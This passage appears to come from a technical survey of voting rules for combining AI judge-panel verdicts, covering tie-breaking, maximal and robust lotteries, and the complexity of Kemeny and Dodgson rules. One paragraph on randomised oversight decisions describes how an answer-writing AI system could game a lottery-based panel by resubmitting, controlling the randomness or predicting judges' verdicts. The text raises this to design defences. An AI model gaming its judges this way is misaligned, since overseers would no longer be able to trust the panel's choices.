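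Small panels produce many such ties. Five judges who vote on every pair can only produce margins of 1, 3 or 5, so with a hundred answers at least 1,650 of the 4,950 pairs must have the same margin. A developer can settle ties with a fixed list, which lets the rule run in polynomial time but favours some answers in advance. *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (2025) proves that this version is P-complete, so it is among the hardest polynomial-time problems and running it on many processors probably doesn't speed it up much.

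A version that treats the answers alike returns every answer that wins under at least one order of the tied verdicts. If only one answer wins, the developer knows that the ties didn't affect the result, which *Practical Algorithms for STV and Ranked Pairs with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (2018) gives as a reason to compute the whole set. But Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that deciding whether a given answer is in that set is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP). *Practical Algorithms for Multi-Stage Voting Rules with Parallel Universes Tiebreaking* (Wang, Sikdar and colleagues, 2019) presents search methods that skip orders that can't produce a new winner and use machine learning to decide which of the rest to try first. Overall, these methods were faster on artificial and real votes than integer programming, a standard approach to NP-hard problems.

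River, a recent variant of ranked pairs, removes the difficulty with a small change. It also skips a verdict if the losing answer already has a locked defeat. Each answer then has at most one locked defeat, and the locked verdicts form a tree with the winner at its root. Döring and colleagues used this structure to find the winners under all possible orders in a single pass, in polynomial time. In the original example, River locks in the same three verdicts as ranked pairs and chooses c.

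For most panels, it is simpler to draw the order of tied verdicts at random after the answers have been collected. This takes polynomial time and favors no answer in advance. Schulze's rule needs no such order, and after the judge's switch it returns c and d as joint winners.

### Maximal lotteries

In the previous section's game, two players each name an answer, and the player whose answer the majority prefers earns one point. Suppose that player instead earns the margin. Naming d against a now earns five points, and naming a against c earns one. The table shows what the row player earns in the example.

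| Row player names | against a | against b | against c | against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| b | −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| d | 5 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

A player who must always name the same answer should choose c, since it loses at most one point. Choosing the answer whose worst loss is smallest is the maximin rule. A player who can choose at random does better, and the best probabilities form a maximal lottery. Linear programming finds them by maximising the player's guaranteed average. Because the game is symmetric, the best guaranteed average is always zero.

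Here the lottery chooses c with probability 5/9, a with probability 3/9 and d with probability 1/9, and never chooses b. Against an opponent who names a, the player loses one point with probability 5/9 (by choosing c) and gains five with probability 1/9 (by choosing d), so the average gain is zero. It is also zero against c and d, and against b the player gains a third of a point on average. When every margin counted as one, the lottery chose a, b and d with equal probability and never chose c.

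A Condorcet winner gets probability one, and answers outside the Smith set get zero. In the nine-judge case, x, y and z each get a third, and w gets zero. The guarantee also means that, for any fixed alternative, a randomly chosen judge prefers the drawn answer at least half of the time, counting it as half a win when the drawn answer is the alternative itself.

However, the probabilities can change abruptly. If one judge switches from c to d, as above, the lottery chooses b with probability 5/9, d with 3/9 and a with 1/9. Changing one verdict out of thirty has moved c from the most likely choice to probability zero. Maximin and Schulze's rule are less sensitive to this change, since both keep c as a joint winner with d.

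### Lotteries in AI evaluation

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, applied the method to choosing among AI models, using votes from people who compared two models' responses. They found the same weakness when groups of voters disagree. In one example, English speakers prefer model 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree on the first two pairs but prefer 3 to 1 by the same majority. If 51% of the votes come from English speakers, model 1 beats both of the others and the lottery always picks it. If 49% do, the majorities form a cycle, and models 1 and 3 each get a probability of about 49.5%.

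Their solution, the robust lottery, treats the groups' shares of the vote as uncertain. It maximises the guaranteed result against an opponent who chooses the rival model and also sets the shares, which must stay within a set distance of those observed. At a distance of zero, this is the ordinary maximal lottery. At the maximum distance of one, it protects the worst-off group, whatever its size. Linear programming can still find the robust lottery.

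The team's main test used about 37,000 votes on 23 models from LMArena, a website where people compare responses to their own prompts. They grouped the votes by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall. The robust lottery at the maximum distance spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

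On votes held back for testing, more robustness raised the win rate in the worst-off group and modestly lowered it in the best-off groups. The gap between win rates on the fitting votes and the held-back votes fell from about six percentage points to two. The worst-off group also did better on HUMAINE, a second collection of votes, where the team grouped voters by ethnicity.

Some of the disagreement between groups may be noise. The language groups disagreed most on how Gemini 2.0 Flash compares with Claude Opus 4, but that result includes only five comparisons in Chinese and ten in Russian.

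A developer could apply the robust lottery to a panel by treating each judge, or each family of similar judges, as a group. This would protect an outvoted judge, which is useful if that judge has noticed a real error. It would also give a faulty or corrupted judge more influence, because at the maximum distance the lottery has to satisfy every group as far as possible.

### Lotteries in AI training

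In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose using maximal lotteries to train AI systems. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and train the AI system to score highly on it. The reward model usually ranks answers as the Borda count would, so it may not rank a Condorcet winner first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead treat the language model itself as a lottery, since it gives each possible answer some probability. They prove that the maximal lottery is the target of Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method that trains a model to do at least as well as any rival model in head-to-head comparisons. The proof assumes that people who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random.

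They tested this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. For each test they generated 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population. In the first population, three voters in five preferred blue to red to green, and the other two preferred red to green to blue. Blue is the Condorcet winner, but red has the higher Borda score. After standard training the model almost always answered red, while after training towards the lottery it almost always answered blue. When the team removed green from the options, standard training switched to blue and the lottery method still gave blue. In a third test, the population's preferences formed a cycle. The lottery method gave each colour about a third of the time, and standard training settled on green.

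These tests confirm that the training can reach the lottery when there are three possible answers and the preferences are known. Real language models choose among an enormous number of texts. Maura-Rivero and colleagues accept that a Condorcet winner is unlikely there and suggest that any answer from the Smith set would be adequate, but this guarantees little when the Smith set contains nearly every answer.

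### Whether an oversight decision should be random

Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour randomness because people have different values, and a model that always gives one group's favourite answer hides the disagreement. This reason applies less well to a panel looking for a correct answer. If judges disagree about whether a proof is valid, some of them are wrong, and a random choice doesn't represent anyone's interests and may sometimes select an invalid proof.

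Randomising still improves the worst case, as measured by the panel's verdicts. In the example, if the developer always chooses c, 60% of the judges prefer a. With the lottery, no alternative is preferred to the option drawn by more than 50% of the judges on average. Refusing to randomise therefore makes the worst case ten percentage points worse in this example, but makes no difference when there is a Condorcet winner. Without the lottery, the decision is repeatable, and an auditor who has the verdicts can confirm it.

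An AI system that writes the answers can also exploit a lottery. If it can resubmit after losing, an answer with a one-in-nine chance of winning each draw has about a 50% chance of winning at least once in six independent draws. Whoever controls the random numbers can choose the winner. The developer would therefore have to allow only one draw and fix its source of randomness before seeing the answers. Even then, the draw hides only the final choice, so a system that can predict the judges' verdicts can calculate the probabilities and write answers that raise its own chance of winning.

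Random choice is easier to justify in training, where one unlucky draw among thousands matters little and variety among similar answers can be useful. For a single important decision, such as whether to run a piece of code, Schulze's rule gives a fixed choice from the Smith set and needs randomness only to break exact ties. The lottery can still serve as a warning, because the panel has no Condorcet winner if the lottery divides its probability among several answers. The developer can then ask more judges or a person before acting.

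## Why the Kemeny and Dodgson rules are hard to compute

Schulze's rule and ranked pairs each give a procedure for finding the winner from the margins. Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, only gives a goal, which is to find the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The goal of Dodgson's rule is to find the answer closest to being a Condorcet winner. Both problems are NP-hard, and two proofs from July 2026 showed that Kemeny's is NP-hard even with three judges.

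### Kemeny's objective as arrows to reverse

Suppose x beats y by p votes to q. An order with x before y contradicts q verdicts. An order with y before x contradicts p verdicts, which is q plus the margin p − q. Adding up all the pairs gives:

verdicts contradicted = minority votes on all pairs + margins of the reversed arrows

The first term is the same for every order, so a Kemeny ranking minimizes the total margin of the arrows it reverses. Reversing those arrows leaves no cycles. Conversely, any set of arrows whose reversal removes every cycle gives an order of the answers. Finding such a set with the smallest total margin is called the weighted feedback arc set problem.

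In the example with five judges, the minority votes add up to eight. The table shows the best order that starts with each answer.

| Order | Arrows reversed | Total margin | Verdicts contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, d, a, b | b→c, a→c, b→d | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 11 |
| b, c, d, a | a→b, a→c | 3 + 1 = 4 | 12 |
| d, a, b, c | c→d, b→d | 3 + 1 = 4 | 12 |
| a, b, c, d | d→a | 5 | 13 |

Kemeny's rule chooses c, but the best orders for b and d contradict only one more verdict out of thirty.

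The arrow from d to a is part of all three cycles, so reversing it removes them all, but it has the largest margin. Reversing three weak arrows also removes the cycles, and their margins add up to less. With many answers, thousands of cycles can share arrows, and the best arrow to reverse in one cycle depends on which arrows are reversed in the others.

The Kemeny winner always comes from the Smith set. If an order ranked any outsider above a member, it would rank some outsider directly above a member. Swapping those two would make the order agree with the majority on that pair and leave every other pair unchanged, so the original order could not have been the best.

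### Hardness with many judges and with few

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard. In *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, Peters (2026) traces how later work proved this for fewer and fewer judges.

The 1989 proof starts from feedback arc set on ordinary directed graphs, which was already known to be NP-hard, and builds a panel whose majorities match the graph. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, describe a 1953 method for doing this. For each arrow from a to b, it adds two judges. The first ranks a, then b, then the remaining answers in a fixed order. The second ranks the remaining answers in reverse order, then a, then b. Both judges rank a above b, and they cancel out on every other pair. With this method, a graph with a hundred arrows needs two hundred judges, far more than any practical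 panel.

Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), who wanted to combine the results of several search engines, proved in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* that finding a Kemeny ranking is hard with four input rankings or any larger even number. In a later explanation of this result, each arrow from x to y is replaced by two arrows, one from x to a new answer z and one from z to y. This doesn't change the smallest number of arrows that must be reversed, and four rankings can produce any graph of this form. With two rankings the problem is easy, because each of them is already a Kemeny ranking.

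Hardness was more difficult to prove for odd panels because they have no ties. An arrow connects every pair of answers, so a proof can't keep two answers from interfering with each other by leaving them unconnected. Whether feedback arc set is NP-hard on tournaments was an open question from 1992 until 2006, when Noga Alon proved that it is. Vincent Conitzer found a more direct proof the same year. In 2019, Georg Bachmeier and colleagues adapted Conitzer's tournaments so that seven rankings could produce them.

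Any hardness result for one panel size extends to panels with two more judges, because adding a ranking and its reverse raises every order's score by the same amount and leaves the best order unchanged. That left only panels of three and five judges unresolved.

Peters had been asking language models to prove the five-judge case, with little success. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found a proof on its own in about 6 hours and 45 minutes. Peters then gave it that proof and notes from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the OpenAI model proved the three-judge case in roughly four hours. Peters simplified the argument with help from both models, and a computer has checked it in Lean. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. Kemeny's rule is therefore NP-hard for every fixed panel size of three or more.

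These proofs all assume that each judge gives a consistent ranking, but AI judges that compare answers in pairs may not. Hardness is then much easier to prove, because a single judge with unrestricted verdicts can produce any tournament. Alon's and Conitzer's results therefore make Kemeny's rule NP-hard even for a panel of one. The problem can be avoided by limiting the number of answers, but not by using fewer judges.

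### Six answers that store a bit

Peters's proof uses a small panel with two equally good orders. Three judges rank six answers as follows:

- Judge 1: A, E, F, B, C, D
- Judge 2: B, D, F, A, C, E
- Judge 3: C, D, E, A, B, F

The judges split 2–1 on every pair. The majority verdicts follow alphabetical order except that D beats A, E beats B, and F beats C, so alphabetical order reverses three of them. The order D, A, E, B, F, C also reverses three, because it puts D above B and C, and E above C. Each of these two orders contradicts 18 of the 45 individual verdicts, and every other order contradicts more.

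To see that no order can reverse fewer than three arrows, consider three cycles that have no arrow in common:

- D beats A, A beats B, B beats D
- E beats B, B beats C, C beats E
- F beats C, C beats D, D beats F

Any order must reverse at least one arrow in each cycle. The same is true of a second set of cycles:

- D beats A, A beats C, C beats D
- E beats B, B beats D, D beats E
- F beats C, C beats E, E beats F

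If an order reverses only three arrows, those three must break all six cycles, so each must appear in both sets. Six arrows do: D→A, E→B, F→C, B→D, C→D and C→E. If the order reverses D→A, it breaks the first cycle of each set. Also reversing B→D or C→D would leave another cycle unbroken, so the other two reversals must be E→B and F→C, which gives alphabetical order. If the order doesn't reverse D→A, it must reverse both B→D and C→D to break those two first cycles. C→E is then the only arrow that breaks both remaining cycles, and reversing it gives the second order.

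The panel can thus store one bit, with the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F standing for one value and the ranking D, A, E, B, F, C for the other. The panel also has two Kemeny winners, A and D.

### How linked copies encode MAX CUT

MAX CUT is a standard NP-hard problem about a graph, which is a set of points with edges between some of them. The task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Peters turns any such graph into a panel of three judges whose Kemeny score gives the answer.

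Each point gets its own copy of the six answers. Alphabetical order puts the point in the left group, and the other order puts it in the right group. The construction replaces each of the six answers with a large block of M answers that all have the same results against everything outside the block. Any third order for a copy would then reverse at least M² extra arrows, which is more than that order could save elsewhere.

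Each edge adds two more answers, called ℓ and r. In the copy for the edge's first endpoint, ℓ loses to A and beats the other five blocks. If the copy is in alphabetical order, ℓ fits between A and B without reversing any arrows. If the copy is in the order D, A, E, B, F, C, every position for ℓ reverses at least M arrows, because putting ℓ before A contradicts A's win and putting it after A contradicts ℓ's win over D.

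The copy for the second endpoint has a similar place for ℓ between E and F. The rest of the construction makes the two places equally good, so ℓ adds the least to the score when at least one endpoint is in the left group. Answer r works the same way for the right group. If the edge runs between the groups, ℓ and r can both go in their best places. If both endpoints are in the same group, one of the answers can't, and the score rises by M. The lowest possible score therefore gives the largest number of edges that can run between the groups. A fast method for Kemeny's rule would also solve MAX CUT quickly and, through it, every problem in NP.

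The panels this produces have few judges but an enormous number of answers. The smallest graph with an edge that fits Peters's construction has seven points and produces a panel with about 172 million answers. Madarasi's version, which uses a different six-answer panel, needs 61,460 answers for a graph of five points. Both chose the block sizes to keep the proofs simple, so panels with fewer answers may also be hard. But the theorems don't imply that a panel comparing ten answers is difficult. Practical solvers exist. Ali and Meila tested 104 algorithms and combinations of them and found that the best choice depends on how much the rankings agree.

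### Finding the score, naming the winner and confirming a ranking

The difficulty of Kemeny's rule depends on what the developer wants to know.

The yes-or-no version of finding the Kemeny score is to decide whether some order contradicts at most k verdicts. This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because such an order is itself a short proof of a "yes", and it is also NP-hard.

Anyone who audits a panel's decision may need to check whether its ranking is a Kemeny ranking. If it isn't, a better order proves it, but there is no known short proof that an order is the best. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and is as hard as any problem there, which confirmed a conjecture from 2013.

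Their proof starts from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every edge of a graph. Confirming that a cover is the smallest possible was already known to be coNP-complete. The proof replaces each point v with an arrow from v to a new point v′, and each edge between v and w with arrows from v′ to w and from w′ to v. This creates the cycle v, v′, w, w′. Removing the arrow for either endpoint breaks the cycle, just as choosing either endpoint covers the edge. A smallest cover therefore corresponds to a smallest set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle, and the method with two judges per arrow turns the new graph into a panel.

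**Naming the winner.** An order that starts with x proves that x can reach a certain score, but not that every other answer does worse. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether x is a Kemeny winner is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ (theta-two-p). This class contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could send one batch of NP questions to a perfect solver and get all the replies at once. Caragiannis, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra explain in *Dodgson’s Rule and Young’s Rule* that asking far fewer questions, roughly the logarithm of the input size, gives the same power if they are asked one after another.

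With such a solver, finding the winner would take little more work than finding the score. Five judges comparing every pair of a hundred answers give 24,750 verdicts, so the score is between 0 and 24,750. Binary search would find it in at most 15 questions to the solver, and one more would show whether any order with that score starts with x.

Madarasi proved that all three results hold for panels of three judges who split 2–1 on every pair.

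### When large majorities make the problem easy

Kemeny's rule is easy to compute if each judge gives a consistent ranking and more than two thirds of the judges support the majority verdict on every pair of answers. If three of these verdicts formed a cycle, the numbers of judges supporting them would add up to more than twice the number of judges. But a consistent judge can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so the total can't be that large. Since every pair has a majority verdict, ruling out cycles of three rules out longer cycles too. The majority verdicts therefore put the answers in order, and that order is the only Kemeny ranking.

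Madarasi proved that this threshold is exact by showing that the problem is NP-hard for every fixed panel size of three or more when the guarantee on each pair is two thirds or less.

| Judges | Smallest majority that guarantees an easy problem | Next smaller majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3–0 | 2–1, hard |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–2, hard |
| 7 | 5–2 | 4–3, hard |
| 9 | 7–2 | 6–3, hard |

The problem is hard for the class of panels with that guarantee as a whole, but many of those panels have no cycles, and their Kemeny rankings are easy to find.

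The cases that are easy to compute help little in choosing between rules, because all Condorcet-consistent rules pick the same winner when the majority verdicts form an order.

The guarantee also fails when judges can be inconsistent. If all five judges prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, their verdicts form a unanimous cycle. A developer can instead check for cycles by counting each answer's wins, because the majority verdicts form an order exactly when no two answers have the same number of wins.

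### Dodgson's rule

Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, described this approach in an 1876 pamphlet on committee votes. The Dodgson score of an answer is the fewest swaps of adjacent answers in the judges' rankings that would make it the Condorcet winner, and the answer with the lowest score wins. Dodgson may not have intended this as a voting rule. Brandt reports in *Some Remarks on Dodgson’s Voting Rule* that Dodgson used it to criticise other methods, and concluded that there should be "no election" if majority preferences remain cyclical.

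Dodgson scores are hard to compute because other answers can stand between an answer and the one it needs to pass. Suppose three judges rank four answers as a, b, x, c; a, c, x, b; and x, a, b, c. Answer x already beats b and c, and it needs one more vote against a. To pass a, x must first pass b in the first ranking or c in the second. Its Dodgson score is therefore 2, although only one of the swaps gains a vote it needs. In larger panels, x may also need votes against some of the answers in its way, so the best choice of where to move it depends on all the rankings together.

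Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that deciding whether a Dodgson score is at most k is NP-complete. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe later proved in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections* that finding the winner is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, as it is for Kemeny's rule. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues note that even approximating the score within a sublogarithmic factor is NP-hard. For a fixed number of answers, the running time is polynomial in the number of judges, but the constant can be very large.

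Dodgson's rule also has faults that would make it a poor choice even if it were easy to compute. Brandt collects four of them.

First, it can choose outside the Smith set. Suppose 29 judges rank four answers as follows:

| Number of judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 10 | D, A, B, C |
| 8 | B, C, A, D |
| 7 | C, A, B, D |
| 4 | D, C, A, B |

Answer D loses to each of the others by 15–14. Moving D from last to first in one ranking takes three swaps and makes it the Condorcet winner. The other answers lose to one another by much larger margins, so D wins under Dodgson's rule although it loses every comparison. It also wins if all the judges reverse their rankings, a fault that maximin also has.

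Second, raising an answer in some rankings can make it lose. In an example with 43 judges, answer A wins with a score of 3. Answer C loses only to B and needs two more votes, but no judge ranks B directly above C, so each vote takes two swaps, or four in total. If five judges who ranked the answers B, A, C, D then move A to the top, B ends up directly above C in their rankings. C now needs only two swaps, fewer than A, so A loses.

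Third, replacing each judge with three identical copies can change the winner. Fourth, adding a near-duplicate of a losing answer can also change the winner. Brandt points out that ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and the minimal covering set have none of these four faults.

### Dodgson's score with free pairwise verdicts

When judges are inconsistent, as in the original panel, the closest equivalent of Dodgson's rule scores each answer by the fewest individual verdicts that would have to change to make it the Condorcet winner. This number is easy to calculate if each verdict can change independently.

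Only verdicts that involve x can help x, and changing one of them affects a single pair. The pairs can therefore be handled separately. With an odd number of judges, overturning a defeat by margin m takes (m + 1)/2 changes, so the score is:

changes needed for x = sum of (m + 1)/2 over all of x's defeats

A computer can find every answer's score in one pass through the margins. The table gives the scores for the original panel and for a panel with three identical copies of each judge, which triples the margins.

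| Answer | Margins of defeat | Changes needed | With three copies of each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| b | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| c | 1, 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| d | 3, 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5 + 2 = 7 |

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes exactly one verdict, so for consistent judges this sum is never more than the Dodgson score. In the example with a, b, x and c, x has a sum of 1 and a Dodgson score of 2. Voting theorists use this sum as a quick approximation of Dodgson's rule.

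The easy version removes one of the faults, because extra support can't make an answer x lose. If a judge changes a verdict to favour x, the sum for x can't rise, the sum for the answer it was compared with can't fall, and no other sum changes. The other faults remain. In the table, b and c tie at first, but c wins alone after the developer copies each judge. In the example with 29 judges, the sums are 5 for A, 7 for B, 4 for C and 3 for D, so the easy version also picks D, which loses to all the others.

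Free verdicts don't make Kemeny's rule easier in the same way, because a Kemeny ranking has to fit all the pairs into a single order. Making x a Condorcet winner only requires fixing the pairs that include x, which can be fixed independently.

### Slater, Banks, the tournament equilibrium set and Stable Voting

Several other Condorcet-consistent rules are also hard to compute. The table lists them with Kemeny's and Dodgson's rules and shows what each chooses in the five-judge example.

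| Rule | Deciding whether a given answer wins | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | polynomial time | a, b |
| Schulze | polynomial time | c |
| Banks set | NP-complete | a, b, d |
| Slater | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | a |
| Kemeny | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | c |
| Dodgson | Θ₂ᵖ-complete | needs consistent rankings |
| Tournament equilibrium set | PSPACE-complete | a, b, d |
| Stable Voting | PSPACE-complete | c |

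Slater's rule works like Kemeny's but ignores the margins, so it picks the order that reverses the fewest arrows. In the example, reversing d→a removes every cycle, so the Slater order is a, b, c, d. This order puts a first even though the panel's only unanimous verdict was for d over a. When all margins are equal, as in the three-judge panels from the hardness proofs, the two rules give the same result.

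An answer belongs to the Banks set if it beats every other answer in some group that contains no cycle, and no answer outside the group beats all of its members. Deciding whether a particular answer belongs is NP-complete, but finding some member is quick. The procedure described earlier for finding one uncovered answer keeps each answer that beats everything kept so far, and the last answer it keeps is always in the Banks set. A developer who needs only one defensible answer can therefore use this set without solving the NP-complete problem.

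The tournament equilibrium set, which Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1990, gives more weight to defeats by strong answers. For each answer y, it applies the same rule to the answers that beat y, and the ones selected are y's serious challengers. It then finds the smallest sets that contain every serious challenger of their members. In the example, a's serious challenger is d, d's is b, and b's is a, so the set is {a, b, d}.

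In 2026 Dickey and Terzoglou proved that deciding whether a given answer belongs to this set is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. It includes NP and Θ₂ᵖ, and most researchers believe it is larger than both. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can win a game of limited length whatever the opponent does.

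As with the Banks set, finding one member can be much easier. Dickey and Terzoglou give a method that takes about n² steps if some answer loses to at most four others. Such an answer always exists with ten or fewer answers, because the average number of defeats is then at most 4.5.

Stable Voting, a rule by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, is also defined recursively, but it uses the margins. Its simpler form removes each answer in turn and finds which answer would win without it. It then chooses the winner with the largest margin over the answer whose removal let it win, counting a defeat as a negative margin. In the example, c wins if b is removed, and it lost to b by only 1. The other removals produce winners that lost to the removed answer by 3 or 5, so c wins overall. The full version considers only answers that are immune to majority complaints, and it also chooses c.

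*Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026) proves that both versions are PSPACE-complete. It also gives an example with fifteen answers in which the simpler version rejects an answer that beats ten of the others and chooses one that beats only one. Counting wins therefore can't replace working through the removals, and a straightforward program has to solve the problem for every subset of the answers. In practice, this limits exact calculation to about 25 to 30 answers.

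## What aggregation costs in judge calls and computing time

A developer who combines verdicts pays for the judges' calls and for the computation that turns the verdicts into a choice. NP-hardness affects only the computation, and at the sizes most panels handle, the calls cost far more.

### Calls for a full set of verdicts

If the developer asks about each pair in both orders, to correct for judges that favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, five judges need ten calls per pair. Sixteen answers give 120 pairs, which take 1,200 calls. Sixty-four answers give 2,016 pairs, which take 20,160 calls, and the judges read each answer 630 times in total.

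Copeland's rule, Schulze's rule, ranked pairs and Kemeny's rule all start from the same table of pairwise results. Replacing Kemeny's rule with one of the others therefore saves computing time but no judge calls. To save many calls, the developer needs a method that can stop before the judges have compared every pair.

Rules that use only who beat whom allow a smaller saving in judge calls, because the developer can stop asking about a pair once three of the five judges agree. If the judges err independently and each is right 75% of the time, the developer needs an average of 3.8 judges per pair. Schulze's rule and Kemeny's need all five because they use the margin of each win.

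### Exact Kemeny for up to about 30 answers

Trying every order repeats work, because many orders share the same lower part. Once an answer is in first place, the best order for the rest doesn't depend on it. Dynamic programming therefore solves each subset of the answers only once, from smallest to largest, and stores its best total. For each subset, it tries each member in first place and adds the margins of that member's defeats within the subset to the stored best total for the remaining members.

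In the example with five judges, any single answer or pair can be ranked without reversing a majority verdict. So can the sets {a, b, c} and {b, c, d}, which contain no cycle. The sets {a, b, d} and {a, c, d} each contain a cycle whose weakest arrow has a margin of 1, so the best ranking of each reverses that one verdict. The last step combines these results.

| First answer | Margins of its defeats | Best total for the other three | Sum |
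|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| b | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| c | 1 + 1 | 1 | 3 |
| d | 3 + 1 | 0 | 4 |

Answer c wins, as before. The last step also gives the best score possible with each answer ranked first, so it shows any ties for Kemeny winner.

Twenty answers have about a million subsets and ten million ways to pair a subset with a first answer, which a computer can work through in about a second. The number of subsets doubles with each extra answer, and memory becomes the limit before computing time does. At four bytes per subset, 30 answers need about 4 gigabytes and 40 need more than 4 terabytes.

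Parameterised algorithms can rank many answers quickly as long as some measure of difficulty stays small. Lv (2014), in *An Analysis of Rank Aggregation Algorithms*, used one that is fast when the judges' rankings are similar. Its running time depends on d, the average number of pairs on which two judges disagree. In a Kemeny ranking, every answer lies within d places of its average position in the judges' rankings, so the method fills the places in order and considers only the answers that could belong in each one. Lv tested it on sets of five rankings of 40 universities and found it competitive with simpler methods when d was not too large.

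However, that condition is strict. Forty answers make 780 pairs, so two judges who disagree on only 5% of them are a distance of 39 apart. A range of 39 places in either direction rules out almost no positions for an answer. The method also needs a consistent ranking from each judge.

### Solving each component separately

The Smith set makes Kemeny's rule easier to compute. A developer can divide the answers into a sequence of components by removing the Smith set, finding the Smith set of the remaining answers, and repeating until none are left. Every answer in one component beats every answer in the later ones. A Kemeny ranking keeps the components in this order for the same reason that its winner comes from the Smith set, so a computer can rank the answers in each component separately and join the results.

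Suppose 20 answers fall into components of 5, 1, 8 and 6. Dynamic programming then handles about 350 subsets instead of about a million. A developer who wants only the winner needs only the first component, which has 32 subsets.

Finding the components takes little more than counting each answer's wins. Among n answers, a group of k gets k(k − 1)/2 wins in total from comparisons within the group and at most k(n − k) from comparisons with the other answers. When the answers are sorted from most wins to fewest, a component ends at each k where the top k answers have k(k − 1)/2 + k(n − k) wins in total.

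How much this helps depends on the noise in the rankings. Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, simulated ten voters ranking 500 options. Each ranking was a noisy copy of one true order, with mistakes common between neighbouring options and rare between distant ones. The table shows the average size of the largest component, and of the largest block left after their further reductions.

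| Chance of ordering two neighbours correctly | Largest component | After further reductions |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 27 | 11 |
| 56% | 58 | 17 |
| 54% | 206 | 30 |
| 53% | 484 | 100 |
| 51% | 500 | 496 |

As noise increases, the components merge into one over a narrow range of noise levels. With AI judges, this may happen at a lower noise level if their errors are independent from pair to pair, because upsets between distant answers are then much more common.

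### Integer programming for larger sets

Integer programming describes the ranking with one yes-or-no variable for each pair of answers, recording which comes first. Two constraints for each set of three answers forbid the two possible cycles, and the objective is to minimise the number of contradicted verdicts. A hundred answers give 4,950 variables and 323,400 constraints. The solver first allows the variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem a linear program. If the solution contains only whole numbers, it is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the solver adds constraints or splits the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

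Settling some pairs in advance makes finding a Kemeny ranking much faster. In the example, every Kemeny ranking must put c above d. If an order had c below d, moving c to just above d would gain c's margin of 3 over d and lose at most 2, the sum of c's defeats by a and b, so the move always improves the order. Similarly, if d were below a, moving it to just above a would gain 5 and lose at most 4. If b were above a, moving it to just below a would gain 3 and lose at most 2. These three facts give the order c, d, a, b without any search.

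Phung and Hamel combine the upward and downward moves into a stronger test and repeat it until it settles no more pairs. The test uses only the margins, so it also works for inconsistent judges. They ran it with Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a MacBook Air. In 2,400 simulated problems with 100 options and between 5 and 20 voters, all but four finished within the 300-second limit. Each of those four had only five voters, whose rankings were close to random.

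The method again finished in time on all but four of about 5,300 real data sets with at least 20 options and at least one cycle or tie. It averaged about three and a half seconds on the largest and noisiest group, where data sets had 321 to 1,080 options. All of these tests used consistent rankings, so they don't show how long the method would take on verdicts from many inconsistent judges.

### When the noise is independent

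In theory, too, typical problems may be easier than the worst case. Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel studied answers with a true order and one verdict per pair, where each verdict is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. They proved in 2008 that a polynomial-time method finds, with high probability, the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts.

The proof depends on the best order being close to the true one: with high probability, every answer is within a constant times log n places of its true position. The method adds the answers one at a time and rearranges them after each addition. Because each answer can move only a short distance, dynamic programming needs to consider only subsets of a small window. A window of c log₂ n answers has n^c subsets, which is polynomial in n.

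This explains why hard cases are rare under such noise, but the method isn't practical because its running time grows as n to a power proportional to 1/γ⁴. Even when verdicts are right 90% of the time, 1/γ⁴ is 39. The result doesn't cover verdicts that an AI system has deliberately influenced, since errors in those verdicts may not be independent.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) also found in simulations that the Kemeny ranking stays close to the true order when voters rank with moderate noise. At the lower of two noise levels, it matched the true order every time. At the higher level, the true order was a Kemeny ranking in 82% of cases.

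### Heuristics and where the hardness begins

A heuristic is faster than an exact method but isn't guaranteed to find the best order. In *Towards Foundation Models for Consensus Rank Aggregation*, Jin, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, the Kemeny Transformer, to build a ranking one item at a time. Training rewarded it for contradicting fewer of the input rankings and took about 58 hours on two graphics processors.

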